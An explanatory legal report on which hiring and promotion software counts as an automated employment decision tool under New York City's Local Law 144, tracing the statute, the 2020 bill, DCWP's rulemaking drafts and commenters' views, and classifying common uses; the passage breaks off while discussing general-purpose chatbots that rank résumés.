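# What counts as an automated employment decision tool under New York City's Local Law 144

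## What does Local Law 144 require, and how does the statute define the tools it covers?

Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates software that employers in New York City use to decide whom to hire or promote. Employers and employment agencies may use an "automated employment decision tool" (AEDT) for these decisions only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and they have notified the people it will assess. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law.

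The City Council passed the bill on November 10, 2021, by 38 votes to 4, according to the Consumer Data Industry Association, a trade group for credit bureaus and background-check companies. Mayor Bill de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed it. Such bills become law after thirty days (Gajda, 2021), and this one was enacted on December 11, 2021 (New York City Administrative Code, 2021). The statute, codified at sections 20-870 to 20-874 of the Administrative Code, took effect on January 1, 2023. DCWP adopted binding regulations under it ("the rules") in April 2023 and began enforcement on July 5, 2023.

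### Duties and penalties

The enacted text, New York City Council's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), allows an employer to use an AEDT only if the tool has had a bias audit within the year before its use. The employer must also have posted on its website a summary of the latest audit results and the tool's "distribution date", which the rules define as the day the employer began using it.

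A bias audit is "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that tests the tool for disparate impact: a worse outcome for one group than for another, whatever anyone intended. The groups are the categories of sex, race and ethnicity that employers already report to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. DCWP's rules, in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), supply the arithmetic. The auditor works out a selection rate for each category, meaning the share of its members who move forward, and compares it with the rate of the most selected category:

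impact ratio = selection rate of the category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

In the rules' worked example, 667 of 1,390 male applicants (48%) and 555 of 1,181 female applicants (47%) move forward, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.979. The example also gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84 relative to white applicants, the most selected group. When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median.

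Section 20-871 sets no minimum audit result for using a tool, so an employer whose tool has a very low impact ratio has met its audit duty once it publishes the summary. The employer may still face a discrimination claim under other law, because section 20-874 preserves applicants' existing rights to sue and the powers of the city's human rights commission.

An employer must notify applicants and employees who live in the city at least ten business days before using an AEDT on them. It must tell them that it will use the tool and which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must also allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, though Local Law 144 does not require the employer to grant one. If the employer's website does not disclose what type of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer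 keeps them, a candidate can ask in writing, and the employer must answer within thirty days.

A first violation costs up to $500, as does any other violation on the same day. Each later violation costs between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so an employer that runs an unaudited tool for thirty days could owe up to $44,000 for the missing audit. Each failure to give notice is also a separate violation.

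If a tool does not meet the definition of an AEDT, the law does not require the employer to have it audited, publish anything or notify anyone, and the employer risks no penalty under the law. The statute also does not require an employer to tell the city or applicants that it has decided its tool falls outside the definition.

### The definition, element by element

Section 20-870 defines an AEDT in one sentence, and software must meet every condition in that sentence to qualify.

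The tool must be a "computational process", which excludes a manager's hunch or a hand-marked paper test. The process must derive from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. Any one of the four is enough, and the statute defines none of them. Data analytics is the broadest, since in ordinary use the term can cover anything from a trained model to a tally of past hires by college. Because the process only has to derive from one of the four, a fixed scoring formula whose weights came from a regression on past employees would seem to qualify, even though the formula does not change as it runs.

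The process must issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". The word "including" introduces examples, so other outputs can count if they similarly condense information about a person into something a recruiter can take in at a glance. Software that only stores and displays full applications does not produce simplified output.

The hardest element to apply is that the employer must use the output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Replacement is fairly easy to recognize, as when the tool rejects everyone below a cutoff and no person looks at the rejected files. Substantial assistance is much less clear. A recruiter who glances at a score after reading the résumé has had some help, but the statute does not define when help becomes substantial. DCWP later supplied a three-part test of how much weight the output carries. Because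 this element depends on how the employer uses the software, the same résumé scorer can be an AEDT at one company and not at another.

The decision must be an "employment decision", which the statute defines as screening applicants for employment or employees for promotion "within the city". The rules define screening as determining whether a person should be selected or advanced. Setting pay, assigning shifts and choosing whom to dismiss are therefore not employment decisions under the statute. DCWP later explained the geographical limit, "within the city", in guidance.

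Lastly, the decisions must "impact natural persons", the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies. Hiring and promotion decisions always do, so this requirement excludes almost no tools that meet the others.

Two examples from a Committee on Technology report, in New York City Council's *Minutes of the Proceedings for the Stated Meeting* (2021), show how the elements work together. The first is Ideal, a Toronto startup that screened résumés for large retailers, collected applicants' shift availability and skills by chatbot, and recommended qualified candidates. The recommendations are simplified output, though a record of who can work Saturdays probably is not. Whether the recommendations made Ideal's system an AEDT would depend on what each retailer did with them. The second example is fast-food franchisees whose centralized system made some assessments of applicants before a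 manager reviewed the applications. The tool replaced a decision if a low assessment kept an application from reaching the manager. If the manager read every application, it is still an open question whether the tool substantially assisted the decision.

### The exclusion clause

A second sentence in section 20-870 excludes from the definition of an AEDT any tool that does not "automate, support, substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions and has no material effect on people. Examples include junk email filters, firewalls, antivirus software, calculators, spreadsheets and databases.

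Because "and" joins the two conditions, a tool must meet both to be excluded. The clause does not exclude a tool that plays no part in any decision but materially affects people in some other way. Read strictly, though, the clause removes nothing, because any tool that meets the first condition does not substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making, and the main definition already leaves it out.

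The word "support" appears in the exclusion but not in the main definition, which leaves some tools neither plainly covered nor plainly excluded. For example, a program might sort applicants by predicted fit for a recruiter who reads every file and treats the order as a minor convenience. The program supports the decision, so the exclusion does not apply. But it may not meet the main definition either, because it does not obviously assist the decision "substantially".

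A rejected applicant's lawyer could argue from this that the Council exempted only tools that give no support at all, so it presumably thought supporting tools were covered, and "substantially" must set a low bar. The employer's lawyer would answer that a tool outside the exclusion must still meet the definition of an AEDT, and that "substantially" would be pointless if mere support were enough. The grammar favors the employer. The applicant's argument keeps some force because the employer's reading makes the entire exclusion merely illustrative, and courts are reluctant to treat a provision as having no effect.

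The statute lists spreadsheets among its examples of exempt tools, which raises a smaller doubt. Suppose an employer builds a regression model in a spreadsheet, uses it to rank applicants and interviews the top ten. That spreadsheet is probably not exempt, because the examples illustrate tools that meet the two conditions for exemption, and it meets neither. Still, an employer could argue that the list names spreadsheets without qualification, and the drafting does not rule that argument out.

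### What changed between the 2020 bill and the statute

Local Law 144 began as Int. 1894-2020, which went to the Committee on Technology on February 27, 2020. A client alert from the law firm Crowell, *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020), and a letter of opposition from the Consumer Data Industry Association (2020) quote the bill's definition in identical words. The committee heard testimony on November 13, 2020. The amended bill that became law, New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, has a drafting stamp dated November 1, 2021, nine days before the vote.

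| | As introduced, 2020 | As enacted, 2021 | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Systems "governed by statistical theory", including regression, neural networks and other learning algorithms | Machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence | Wider |
| What the tool does | "Automatically filters" people so as to establish a preferred candidate | Issues a score, classification, recommendation or other simplified output | Wider |
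| Role in the decision | Automatic filtering | Substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision making | Mixed |
| Kind of decision | Hiring, pay and any other term, condition or privilege of employment | Screening for hiring or promotion | Narrower |
| People assessed | Candidates and "prospective candidates" | Candidates for employment and employees considered for promotion | Narrower for people who have not applied |
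| Who must have the audit | Sellers of tools | Employers and employment agencies that use tools | Wider |

Shifting the audit duty from sellers to users probably brought in more tools than any other change. Under the 2020 bill, a developer could not sell a tool in the city unless it had been audited in the past year, and had to offer the buyer a yearly audit at no extra cost. The employer's main duty was to notify candidates within thirty days of using the tool. In *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz*, Schwarz (2020) objected on behalf of the New York Civil Liberties Union that an employer could keep using an unaudited tool it already had, and that the bill would not cover tools built in-house, such as an Amazon recruiting system that reporters had found to be sexist. The enacted text closes both gaps. Schwarz also complained that the bill covered only the filtering of preferred candidates and should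 extend to rejecting, removing and rating people. Under the enacted text, a score or classification counts even if it doesn't identify a preferred candidate.

The range of techniques grew less than it seems, because "statistical theory" already covered most of what vendors sold as machine learning. The clearest additions are artificial intelligence that does not rely on statistics, such as a system of hand-written rules, and whatever "data analytics" covers beyond statistical models.

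The Council narrowed the law most clearly in the kinds of decision it covers. In *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq*, Cahn (2020), speaking for the privacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, had urged the Council to broaden the law by naming promotions, scheduling and raises. The final text names promotion but drops pay and every other term of employment. It also drops "help to decide" from the old definition of an employment decision, a phrase the Consumer Data Industry Association had attacked as "so broad that it means nothing and everything". The association wanted to protect software that checks identity documents and licenses.

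Other amendments changed what employers must do when they use a covered tool, but not which tools are covered. Under the 2020 version, the audit would have assessed a tool's predicted compliance with the city's anti-discrimination provisions, which protect age, disability and sexual orientation, among other traits. Raghavan (2020), in *Testimony of Manish Raghavan before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, warned that no auditor can test for traits on which vendors hold no data. The minimum testing required by the enacted version covers only sex, race and ethnicity. That version also adds a requirement that the auditor be independent, which both Schwarz and Cahn had sought.

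The definition of the tool's role in the decision also changed, though it is hard to say whether the change broadened or narrowed coverage. A tool no longer has to filter anyone automatically, so a score that a recruiter weighs alongside other things can now qualify. But the assistance has to be substantial, a word that the 2020 definition of a tool did not include. In a letter attached to Cahn's testimony, twelve civil rights, labor and civil society groups had proposed covering any system that aims to "automate, aid, or replace human decision-making". The Council's main definition uses "substantially assist" instead of "aid". Its exclusion clause, which uses "automate, support, substantially assist or replace", is oddly close to the groups' version. The Council did not define "substantially" in either place.

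## How did the city's rules narrow the definition, and why?

Local Law 144 does not define "substantially," so DCWP defined it by rule. It published a first draft on September 23, 2022, a second on December 23, 2022, and the final text in April 2023. All three versions define the phrase "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" by listing three ways of using a tool's output. Software that an employer uses in any other way is not an AEDT. Most of the narrowing came in the first draft. The December draft narrowed the definition further by deleting two words, and the April text widened a different part of it.

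### What changed from draft to draft

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection first proposed covering tools whose output an employer used "to overrule or modify conclusions derived from other factors including human decision-making" (*Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules*, 2022). Its second notice of the same title (2022) dropped "or modify", and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* kept the shorter wording.

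| Element of section 5-300 | September 2022 | December 2022 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the output does to other conclusions | "overrule or modify" | "overrule" | "overrule" |
| How the developer tests the model | "refined through cross-validation or by using training and testing data" | Same as September | Deleted |
| What the computer helps to identify | Inputs, their relative importance "and other parameters" | Same as September | Inputs, their relative importance "and, if applicable, other parameters" |
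| Whom a tool screens | "someone" | A "candidate for employment or employee being considered for promotion" | Same as December |

DCWP gave only a brief reason for deleting "or modify". Its December notice includes "Modifying the definition of AEDT to ensure it is focused" in a list of changes made after reading comments. The April notice rewords this as "to ensure greater focus". DCWP did not explain in either notice which uses it thought the first draft had wrongly covered.

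Lawyers disagreed at the time about how much the two words added. The law firm Proskauer advised in *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law* (2022) that even under the September draft, the law probably did not cover a tool unless its output was the most significant factor or the only one. Two attorneys at the firm Littler, writing for the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), thought the draft also covered a tool used to modify a conclusion based on other factors.

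Littler's reading is closer to the text. A recruiter who ranks an applicant fifth, sees her score and moves her up to third has modified a conclusion, even if the score carried little weight. On that reading, the September draft covered almost any output that affected a decision, and the deletion narrowed the definition considerably. The nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology's *Revised Proposed Rules to Implement Local Law 144 of 2021* (2023) called the result "a loophole that could swallow the law".

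### The three-part test

Under the final rules, an employer uses a tool to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions only if it does at least one of the following:

1. It relies "solely" on the simplified output, "with no other factors considered".
2. It uses the output as one of a set of criteria and gives it more weight than any other criterion in the set.
3. It uses the output to overrule conclusions that it drew from other factors, including a person's judgment.

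Sole reliance is the hardest condition to meet. An employer meets it by automatically rejecting everyone who scores below 60. If the employer also checks whether each applicant holds a required license, it has considered another factor. The tool then counts only if the employer gives the score more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

The condition on weight compares criteria with one another and sets no minimum. *Proposed Rules to Implement Local Law 144 of 2021* (2022), the Center for Democracy & Technology's comments on the first draft, pointed out that a tool with 40% of the weight might fall outside the definition if another factor counted as much, while a tool with 15% might qualify if every other factor counted for less. The rules also don't explain how to compare weights when a recruiter forms an overall impression instead of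 adding up points.

Overruling requires an earlier conclusion that the output reverses. For example, a recruiter rejects an applicant, but the employer interviews him anyway because he scored well. Nothing is overruled when the score matches the recruiter's decision, and the same seems true when it helps an undecided recruiter decide, since she had not yet reached a conclusion.

The ordinary meaning of "substantially assist" is wider than DCWP's test. The Center for Democracy & Technology quoted a dictionary that defines "substantial" as "of ample or considerable amount, quantity, size, etc". Someone who writes a third of a report has substantially assisted its main author, but DCWP's test excludes comparable help from a tool. It also excludes a score that ties with an interview for the greatest weight, and one that reorders a shortlist without reversing anyone's decision. The group asked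 DCWP either to leave the phrase undefined or to cover any output that is "an important or significant factor in an employment decision".

The research institute Data & Society made a different complaint in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. It argued that employers mostly use these tools to pick a pool of candidates, and that people still make the final choice. A rule limited to tools that replace human judgment "either entirely or predominantly" would therefore miss most of the job seekers whom software scores.

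DCWP answered part of this objection in April. It added a sentence to the rules' example of a résumé-screening tool, explaining that the employer needs a bias audit even though it uses the tool only early in the process and not for the final hiring decision. So a scorer that alone determines who gets an interview is an AEDT, however managers later choose among the people they interview. The objection still holds for a tool used at that early stage if a recruiter gives its score no more weight than another factor.

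### Which techniques count

The statute does not define "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". DCWP defined the four terms together as a group of mathematical, computer-based techniques that meet two conditions.

First, the techniques must generate a prediction or a classification. A prediction is an expected outcome, such as an applicant's likelihood of success in the job. A classification assigns the applicant to a group, for example by skill set or aptitude.

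Second, a computer must "at least in part" identify the inputs, their relative importance and, if applicable, the model's other parameters, in order to improve the accuracy of the prediction or classification. This condition distinguishes between formulas that people write by hand and models that learn from data. If a hiring manager decides that a degree is worth ten points and each year of experience is worth two, a program that adds up the points is outside the definition. The program is probably inside it if software calculates those values from the records of past employees.

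The rule's wording is ambiguous when an analyst picks five variables and a regression sets only their weights. An employer could argue that the computer must help choose both the inputs and their relative importance. The more natural reading is that "at least in part" applies to the whole list, so setting the weights is enough.

An employer that asks a general-purpose chatbot built on a large language model to rate résumés might argue that the tool falls outside the definition, because the computer learned its parameters to predict text rather than a candidate's fit for a job. The argument is weak, since the chatbot is still classifying applicants and its developer trained it to give accurate answers, but the rules do not expressly exclude it. DCWP had little reason to consider this argument in 2022.

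The third condition in both 2022 drafts was that the inputs and parameters be refined through cross-validation or with training and testing data. These methods check a model on cases it has not learned from. A developer might fit the model to 80% of past applicants and test it on the other 20%; cross-validation repeats this with a different portion held back each time. A vendor that tested its model properly would therefore have needed an audit, while an employer that fitted a regression once to all its old hiring records, and never checked whether it worked on anyone new, could have used it without one.

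In April, DCWP deleted the condition from the definition of these techniques, saying the purpose was "to expand its scope". The new words "if applicable" widened the definition slightly more by making clear that a simple model with no parameters beyond its inputs and their weights can qualify. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, listed the expanded definition among the most significant changes since December.

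The final rules define this element more broadly than the drafts did, but still more narrowly than the statute. They exclude data analytics, and artificial intelligence that does not rely on statistics, when people choose all the inputs and weights.

### Simplified output, and the exception for transcripts

DCWP defined simplified output as a prediction or classification of the kind just described, so an output counts only if a qualifying technique produced it. Under the rules, it can take the form of a score (such as a rating of technical skills), a tag or category, a recommendation (such as whether to interview someone), or a ranking (such as a list ordered by how well cover letters match the job description). This definition hardly changed between September and April.

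One of the rules' examples of simplified output, "categorizing a candidate's resume based on key words," fits badly with the rest. The most basic keyword filters look for words that a recruiter typed in, so the computer identifies neither the inputs nor their importance. Since the definition of simplified output refers back to the definition of the techniques, the example presumably means software that has learned which words matter.

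The definition excludes tools that "translate or transcribe existing text", such as a program that converts a résumé from a PDF or transcribes a recorded interview. Schwarz, commenting for the New York Civil Liberties Union in October 2022, objected that transcription tools have known racial biases and that employers could feed their transcripts into other hiring software. The exception does limited harm if that other software is an AEDT, because the audit compares final scores or selection rates by race, which would reflect errors in the transcript. But Local Law 144 does not require anyone to measure the effect when a recruiter reads a garbled transcript and marks the applicant down.

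### What employers and advocates wanted

Employers and their lawyers mainly asked for certainty. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw, in *Comments Regarding Proposed Rules to the Use of Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), argued that employers could not tell from the statute or the first draft which processes were covered, and that covering every recruitment tool would impose "crippling costs". It wanted DCWP to name the specific processes covered. It also worried about background checks and about searches of résumé databases for people who had not applied. DCWP largely addressed the concern about searches. Its September draft already defined a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, and in December it added that term to the definition of "screen" and to the audit rules, much as the firm had asked.

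Employers also pointed to the number of applications they receive. NYU Langone Health told DCWP that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one fiscal year, about 29 for each, and that it could not process them without data analytics. However, its main complaint was about the ten-day notice period, and it asked for a healthcare exemption rather than a narrower definition.

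SHRM had said the statute cast "a very wide net". In *Comments regarding the revised rule* (2023), it maintained that the December definition "remains broad" and might capture software that only sorts applicants by the days and places they can work. This concern seems misplaced, because software that does nothing else has no weights for a computer to identify. SHRM also asked DCWP to exclude skill-screening technologies and personality assessments. That would have removed many of the tools the law was most clearly meant to cover. DCWP itself uses a rating of technical skills as an example of a score.

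In *Public Comments on Proposed Rule Amendments* (2023), the software company Workday praised the December version of the definition as "targeted in scope" and urged DCWP to keep it, though it thought the amendments as a whole were a step backwards, chiefly because they barred employers from auditing themselves. DCWP rejected a proposal from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to narrow the definition much further. The Chamber's letter, in New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), proposed striking the conditions on weight and overruling, so that only a tool that was the sole factor in a decision would qualify.

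Schwarz noted that an employer could use two tools, weight them equally, and have neither count as an AEDT. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted in its January 2023 letter that employers would describe every use of an algorithm as part of a "holistic inquiry" in which no factor weighs more than the rest, and that the city would struggle to prove otherwise.

The firm's proposed fix would have made the definition too broad. It asked DCWP to restore "or modify" and to strike the requirement that the output outweigh every other criterion. Any output used as one criterion among several would then have qualified, however minor, and "substantially" would have had no effect. The Center for Democracy & Technology's "important or significant factor" stays closer to the statute but has the vagueness employers were complaining about.

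Commenters also disagreed about the technical definition. In the first round, Mike Fetzer, an individual commenter, suggested that DCWP remove the terms "data analytics" and "statistical modelling", which it could not do because they are in the statute. In the second round, he proposed a fuller explanation of cross-validation, while Data & Society objected that the definition focused on how developers build models and should instead cover "any use of algorithmic scoring". DCWP's deletion of the cross-validation condition brought the definition closer to Data & Society's position, though DCWP did not attribute the change to any particular comment.

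An employer that combines scores by a written formula can easily check whether the tool's output has the largest weight. The test is harder to apply than it looks when recruiters read a file, look at a score and then decide, because there are no numerical weights to compare.

### Can an agency define a statutory phrase this tightly?

DCWP relied on general rulemaking powers in the City Charter and the Administrative Code. Before DCWP published each draft, the city's Law Department certified that the proposal was "drafted so as to accomplish the purpose of the authorizing provisions of law".

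The certificate that accompanied the September draft is weak evidence that the definition matches the statute, because it comes from a standard check that the city's own lawyers do before publication.

New York courts generally refuse to apply a rule that contradicts the statute it implements. They defer to an agency more readily on questions that require its expertise than on the meaning of ordinary words. In DCWP's favor, the Council chose a vague word, and an agency that imposes daily penalties has good reason to give employers a clear rule.

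The condition on weight looks like the part of DCWP's test most open to challenge. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" someone's judgment. Sole reliance and overruling both describe replacement. Only the condition on weight describes assistance, and it covers a tool only if its output counts for more than any other criterion. It can therefore include a tool given 15% of the weight, if every other criterion gets less, and exclude one given 40%, if another gets more. It is hard to find a meaning of "substantially" that fits both results. The Council had also dropped the 2020 bill's requirement that a tool "automatically filters" candidates, which suggests that it wanted to cover tools with less control over the outcome.

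No court appears to have ruled on the narrowed definition, and no lawsuit challenging it has come to light. Employers have little reason to challenge a rule that spares them audits. Rejected applicants have more reason, but an employer that considers its tool outside the definition does not have to tell them it used the tool.

The definition has not changed. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, lists it as adopted, effective July 5, 2023, and shows no later amendment.

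The Council has since reused its definition unchanged in Local Law 25 of 2026 (New York City Council, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools and AEDTs affect the city's own employees. The law defines an AEDT by citing section 20-870 and does not mention DCWP's rules, whose definitions apply only "as used in this subchapter". The officials who carry out the study could therefore read "substantially assist" more broadly than DCWP does.

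### A broader definition in Albany

New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), a pending bill introduced on February 12 as A10251, copies much of the city's definition but omits the word "substantially". It covers any process that an employer uses "to assist or replace human discretionary decision making" and that materially affects people, so a score that a recruiter treats as a minor factor could qualify. The bill also covers pay, schedules, discipline and dismissal, which Local Law 144 does not.

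The bill uses tests close to DCWP's, but to limit how employers rely on automated systems, not to define which systems it covers. An employer could not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If it relied "primarily" on the system's output, a person would have to review that output along with any other relevant information. Employers would have to notify job applicants about any tool that met the broad definition, whatever weight they gave it. Because the bill does not require a bias audit, a broad definition would cost employers less than it would under the city's law.

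## Which hiring and promotion uses fall inside or outside the law?

An employer can work out whether Local Law 144 covers a particular use of software by asking five questions:

1. Is the person an applicant for a specific position, or an employee being considered for promotion?
2. Is the job, or the employment agency filling it, tied to New York City?
3. Does the tool use a technique that meets the rules' definition?
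4. Does it produce a simplified output about the person?
5. Does the employer rely on that output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions?

A use falls outside the law if the answer to any of these questions is no. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls the analysis "highly fact-specific" and advises employers to examine how they weigh each tool's output in practice.

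The statute and the rules are binding. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools: Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) ("the FAQ") and the slides it presented to auditors, *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), show how the agency reads the law, but a court could read it differently.

### Applicants and employees

Only people who have applied for a particular job count as candidates under DCWP's final rules. DCWP therefore concludes in its FAQ that an employer needs no audit to scan a résumé bank, contact potential candidates or invite applications.

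The law does not cover a recruiter's use of a matching tool to search 10,000 stored résumés and invite the best 50 people to apply, even if the tool alone chooses the 50. If 30 of them apply and the same tool decides which ones get interviews, the law covers that second use. Someone who applied for an accounting job last year is probably not a candidate for a different vacancy this year just because a search turns up their résumé, though DCWP has not addressed that case.

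The rules do not define when an employee is "being considered for promotion". An employee who applies for an internal vacancy clearly is. It is less clear whether an employer is considering its whole workforce when software scans everyone and names ten people who are ready for management. The law probably covers the scan, because it determines who has a chance of promotion. The employer could argue that it considered only those ten, and that the scan was like a search of a résumé bank. But résumé bank searches are exempt because a candidate must have applied, and the rules contain no such requirement for employees.

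Performance scores can be inside or outside the law depending on how the employer uses them. The law firm Windels Marx, in *Navigating the Legal Landscape of AI Hiring Tools* (2023), lists pay, dismissal, benefits, workforce monitoring and performance evaluation among the uses outside it. Another law firm warns on JD Supra that the law could still cover productivity and monitoring tools if an employer uses their scores to screen employees for promotion. These readings are compatible, since a sales rating is outside the law if it only sets bonuses but inside if it determines who becomes a manager.

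An employer may collect scores for months before deciding to use them for promotions, which makes it hard to time the notice. In its slides, DCWP recommends telling all staff at least ten business days before a covered tool starts assessing their performance.

### Where the job is

The statute has two location tests. It defines employment decisions as screening "within the city", but requires notice only to a person who "resides in the city". DCI Consulting's *NYC Employers Face Ambiguities in AI Bias Law* attributed some of the confusion about which employers the law covers to these two phrases. The law firm Windels Marx thought in May 2023 that the law probably applied only to city residents seeking jobs in the city. Perkins Coie, another law firm, described a much wider reach, covering employers located in the city and those with candidates or employees who live there.

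Under DCWP's FAQ, whether an employer needs an audit depends on where the job is located, and whether an applicant must receive notice depends on where she lives.

An employer needs an audit if the job is at a New York City office at least part of the time. A job done in Manhattan two days a week and at home in Connecticut the other three is covered. Although the FAQ mentions only offices, DCWP's slides refer to any "position located in NYC", which would include a shop or warehouse.

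A fully remote job is covered if the location associated with it is an office in the city. The slides divide remote jobs by where the employer has offices:

- If its only office is in New York City, it needs an audit.
- If it has no office in the city, it does not, even when the applicant lives in Brooklyn.
- If it has offices both inside and outside the city, the answer requires a "fact specific analysis".

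DCWP did not explain which facts matter in that analysis. In *Gauging The Scope Of NYC's New AI Employment Law*, Mufson, DiGennaro and Lamm (2023) asked whether a remote job is associated with a New York office if the employee reports to a supervisor there, visits occasionally or is on a payroll run from the city. A job posting that assigns the position to the New York office would presumably be good evidence of that association, but the FAQ does not settle any of these cases.

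The FAQ applies a broader test to employment agencies. It covers any agency located in the city, and an agency elsewhere if the job meets the tests above. On a literal reading, a Manhattan agency needs an audit to screen applicants for a job in Chicago, while a Manhattan employer filling its own Chicago job does not. But DCWP's slides state that positions outside the city require no audit or notice, and they make no exception for agencies. The conflict probably comes from the statute, where "within the city" could refer to the location of the screening or of the job. A cautious agency would follow the FAQ because it addresses agencies directly.

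The statute's wording limits the notice requirement to city residents, and DCWP gives no separate policy reason for the limit. If a New Jersey resident applies for a Manhattan office job, the employer needs an audit but does not have to notify her. If a Brooklyn resident applies for a job at the same company's Newark office, the company needs neither an audit nor a notice. Few employers will have to sort applicants by address, because the rules let them post the notice on their website's careers page. The audit covers nonresidents too, because the rules base selection rates on everyone in a category who applied.

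### Early-stage screening

According to the FAQ, the law applies to screening "at any point in the hiring or promotion process". An employer therefore has to compare a tool with the other criteria it uses at that stage, not with what it learns about the applicant later. Otherwise the employer could describe a score that decides who gets an interview as minor compared with the interview, a work sample and references.

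The order of events within a stage can also affect whether the law applies. In DCWP's example of overruling, recruiters read the résumés and select ten applicants to interview, and software then removes those who are not a "good fit". The law covers this because the software reverses a choice the recruiters had already made. If they had seen the software's ratings while choosing the ten, there would have been no earlier conclusion to overrule, and coverage would depend on how much weight they gave the ratings.

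### How much weight is too much?

A tool's score that has 20% of the weight meets the condition on weight if eight other criteria have 10% each, but a score that has 50% does not if an interview has the other 50%. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the rules.

The result can also depend on how the employer divides its criteria. A score with 40% of the weight does not meet this condition if a single interview rating has the other 60%. If the interviewer instead records three ratings worth 20% each, the score becomes the most heavily weighted criterion, even though the interview still counts for 60% in total.

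Even a clear set of percentages can be misleading, because a criterion's influence on the ranking also depends on how widely its scores vary. Suppose an employer averages four scores, each with 25% of the weight, and that the scores are statistically independent. The tool's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, while those for the interview, work sample and references each have a standard deviation of 5. The tool's share of the variance in the total is:

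20² ÷ (20² + 5² + 5² + 5²) = 400 ÷ 475 ≈ 84%

The equal weights cancel out of the calculation. An applicant who scores one standard deviation above average on the tool gains 5 points in the total, while one who does equally well in the interview gains only 1.25. The tool therefore largely determines the ranking, even though its assigned weight is the same as every other criterion's.

The law can also cover a tool that contributes little to the variation in total scores. If the tool has 40% of the weight and a standard deviation of 2.5, and three other independent criteria each have 20% of the weight and a standard deviation of 10, the tool accounts for about 8% of the variance. The law still covers it because its stated weight is the largest.

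The rules do not define how to measure weight. "Weighted more than any other criterion" most naturally refers to the weights an employer assigns, which are also easier to check. Measuring how much each criterion actually affects the result would fit the phrase "substantially assist" better, but an employer would need data on its applicants to tell whether the law applied, and the answer could change from one vacancy to the next. If the criteria are independent, rescaling all scores to the same standard deviation would remove most of the difference between the two measures.

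When recruiters use no formula, the evidence has to come from what they did. Windels Marx gives the example of a tool that sorts applicants into "extremely qualified," "moderately qualified," and "less qualified." If nobody in the lowest group ever advances, the law probably covers the tool, whatever the employer's written policy. In its slides, DCWP advises employers to keep records of how they used each tool and any other methods they used to evaluate people.

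### Common uses

The table applies to jobs in the city and, except where noted, to people who have applied for them. Any score or ranking is assumed to come from a model that meets the rules' technique definition.

| Use | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting everyone below a cutoff score, with no other factor considered | Inside | Settled by the rules |
| Ranking applicants, with a recruiter who stops reading once the interview slots are full | Probably inside | Inference |
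| Ranking applicants, with a recruiter who reads every file and gives the order little weight | Probably outside | Inference |
| Screening résumés to decide who gets an interview | Inside if the output meets the three-part test | Settled by the rules and the FAQ |
| Scoring applicants for "culture fit" | Inside if the output meets the three-part test | Rules' example, which assumes that the tool is an AEDT |
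| Filtering by keywords that a recruiter chose | Probably outside | Inference from the technique definition |
| Transcribing an interview | Outside | Settled by the rules |
| Transcribing an interview and scoring the answers | Inside if the score meets the three-part test | Inference |
| Searching résumé banks, contacting people or inviting applications | Outside | Rules' definition of a candidate, confirmed by the FAQ |
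| Scoring employees to decide promotions | Inside if the score meets the three-part test | Settled by the statute and the rules |
| Deciding pay, discipline or dismissal | Outside | Settled by the statute |

Rankings that only set the reading order are the hardest of these uses to classify. Suppose 300 people apply, and a recruiter reads down the ranked list until she finds ten to interview, stopping after 60 files. She used her own judgment on those 60, but the other 240 were passed over solely because of their ranking. The employer could argue that it never made a "determination" about the people whose files nobody opened. That argument seems weak, since the employer filled the job without them. Windels Marx reaches a similar conclusion about a clearer case, in which an employer advances the top 20 of 100 résumés and rejects the other 80 based on ranking alone.

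The rules include an example in which an employer "uses an AEDT" to score applicants for "culture fit", and they show how to audit the scores. The example confirms that a score for something as vague as culture fit can be a simplified output. But it starts with a tool that already meets the definition and leaves out how much weight the employer gives the score, so it does not establish that the law covers every such score.

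### Language models

Neither the rules nor the FAQ mentions language models, so whether the law covers them has to be inferred. Suppose a recruiter gives a general-purpose chatbot 40 résumés and a job description, asks for a ranking, and interviews the top five without reading the rest. The people have applied for a specific job, a ranking is a simplified output, and the recruiter relies on it alone. The statute's term "artificial intelligence," read in its ordinary sense, also covers the chatbot. The only real doubt is whether the chatbot meets the narrower definition of that term in the rules.

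An employer could argue that the definition covers only models trained to assess applicants, and that a language model's parameters were trained to predict text. Developers usually train the model further to give answers that people or automated graders rate highly, but for a general-purpose chatbot, this training doesn't focus specifically on hiring.

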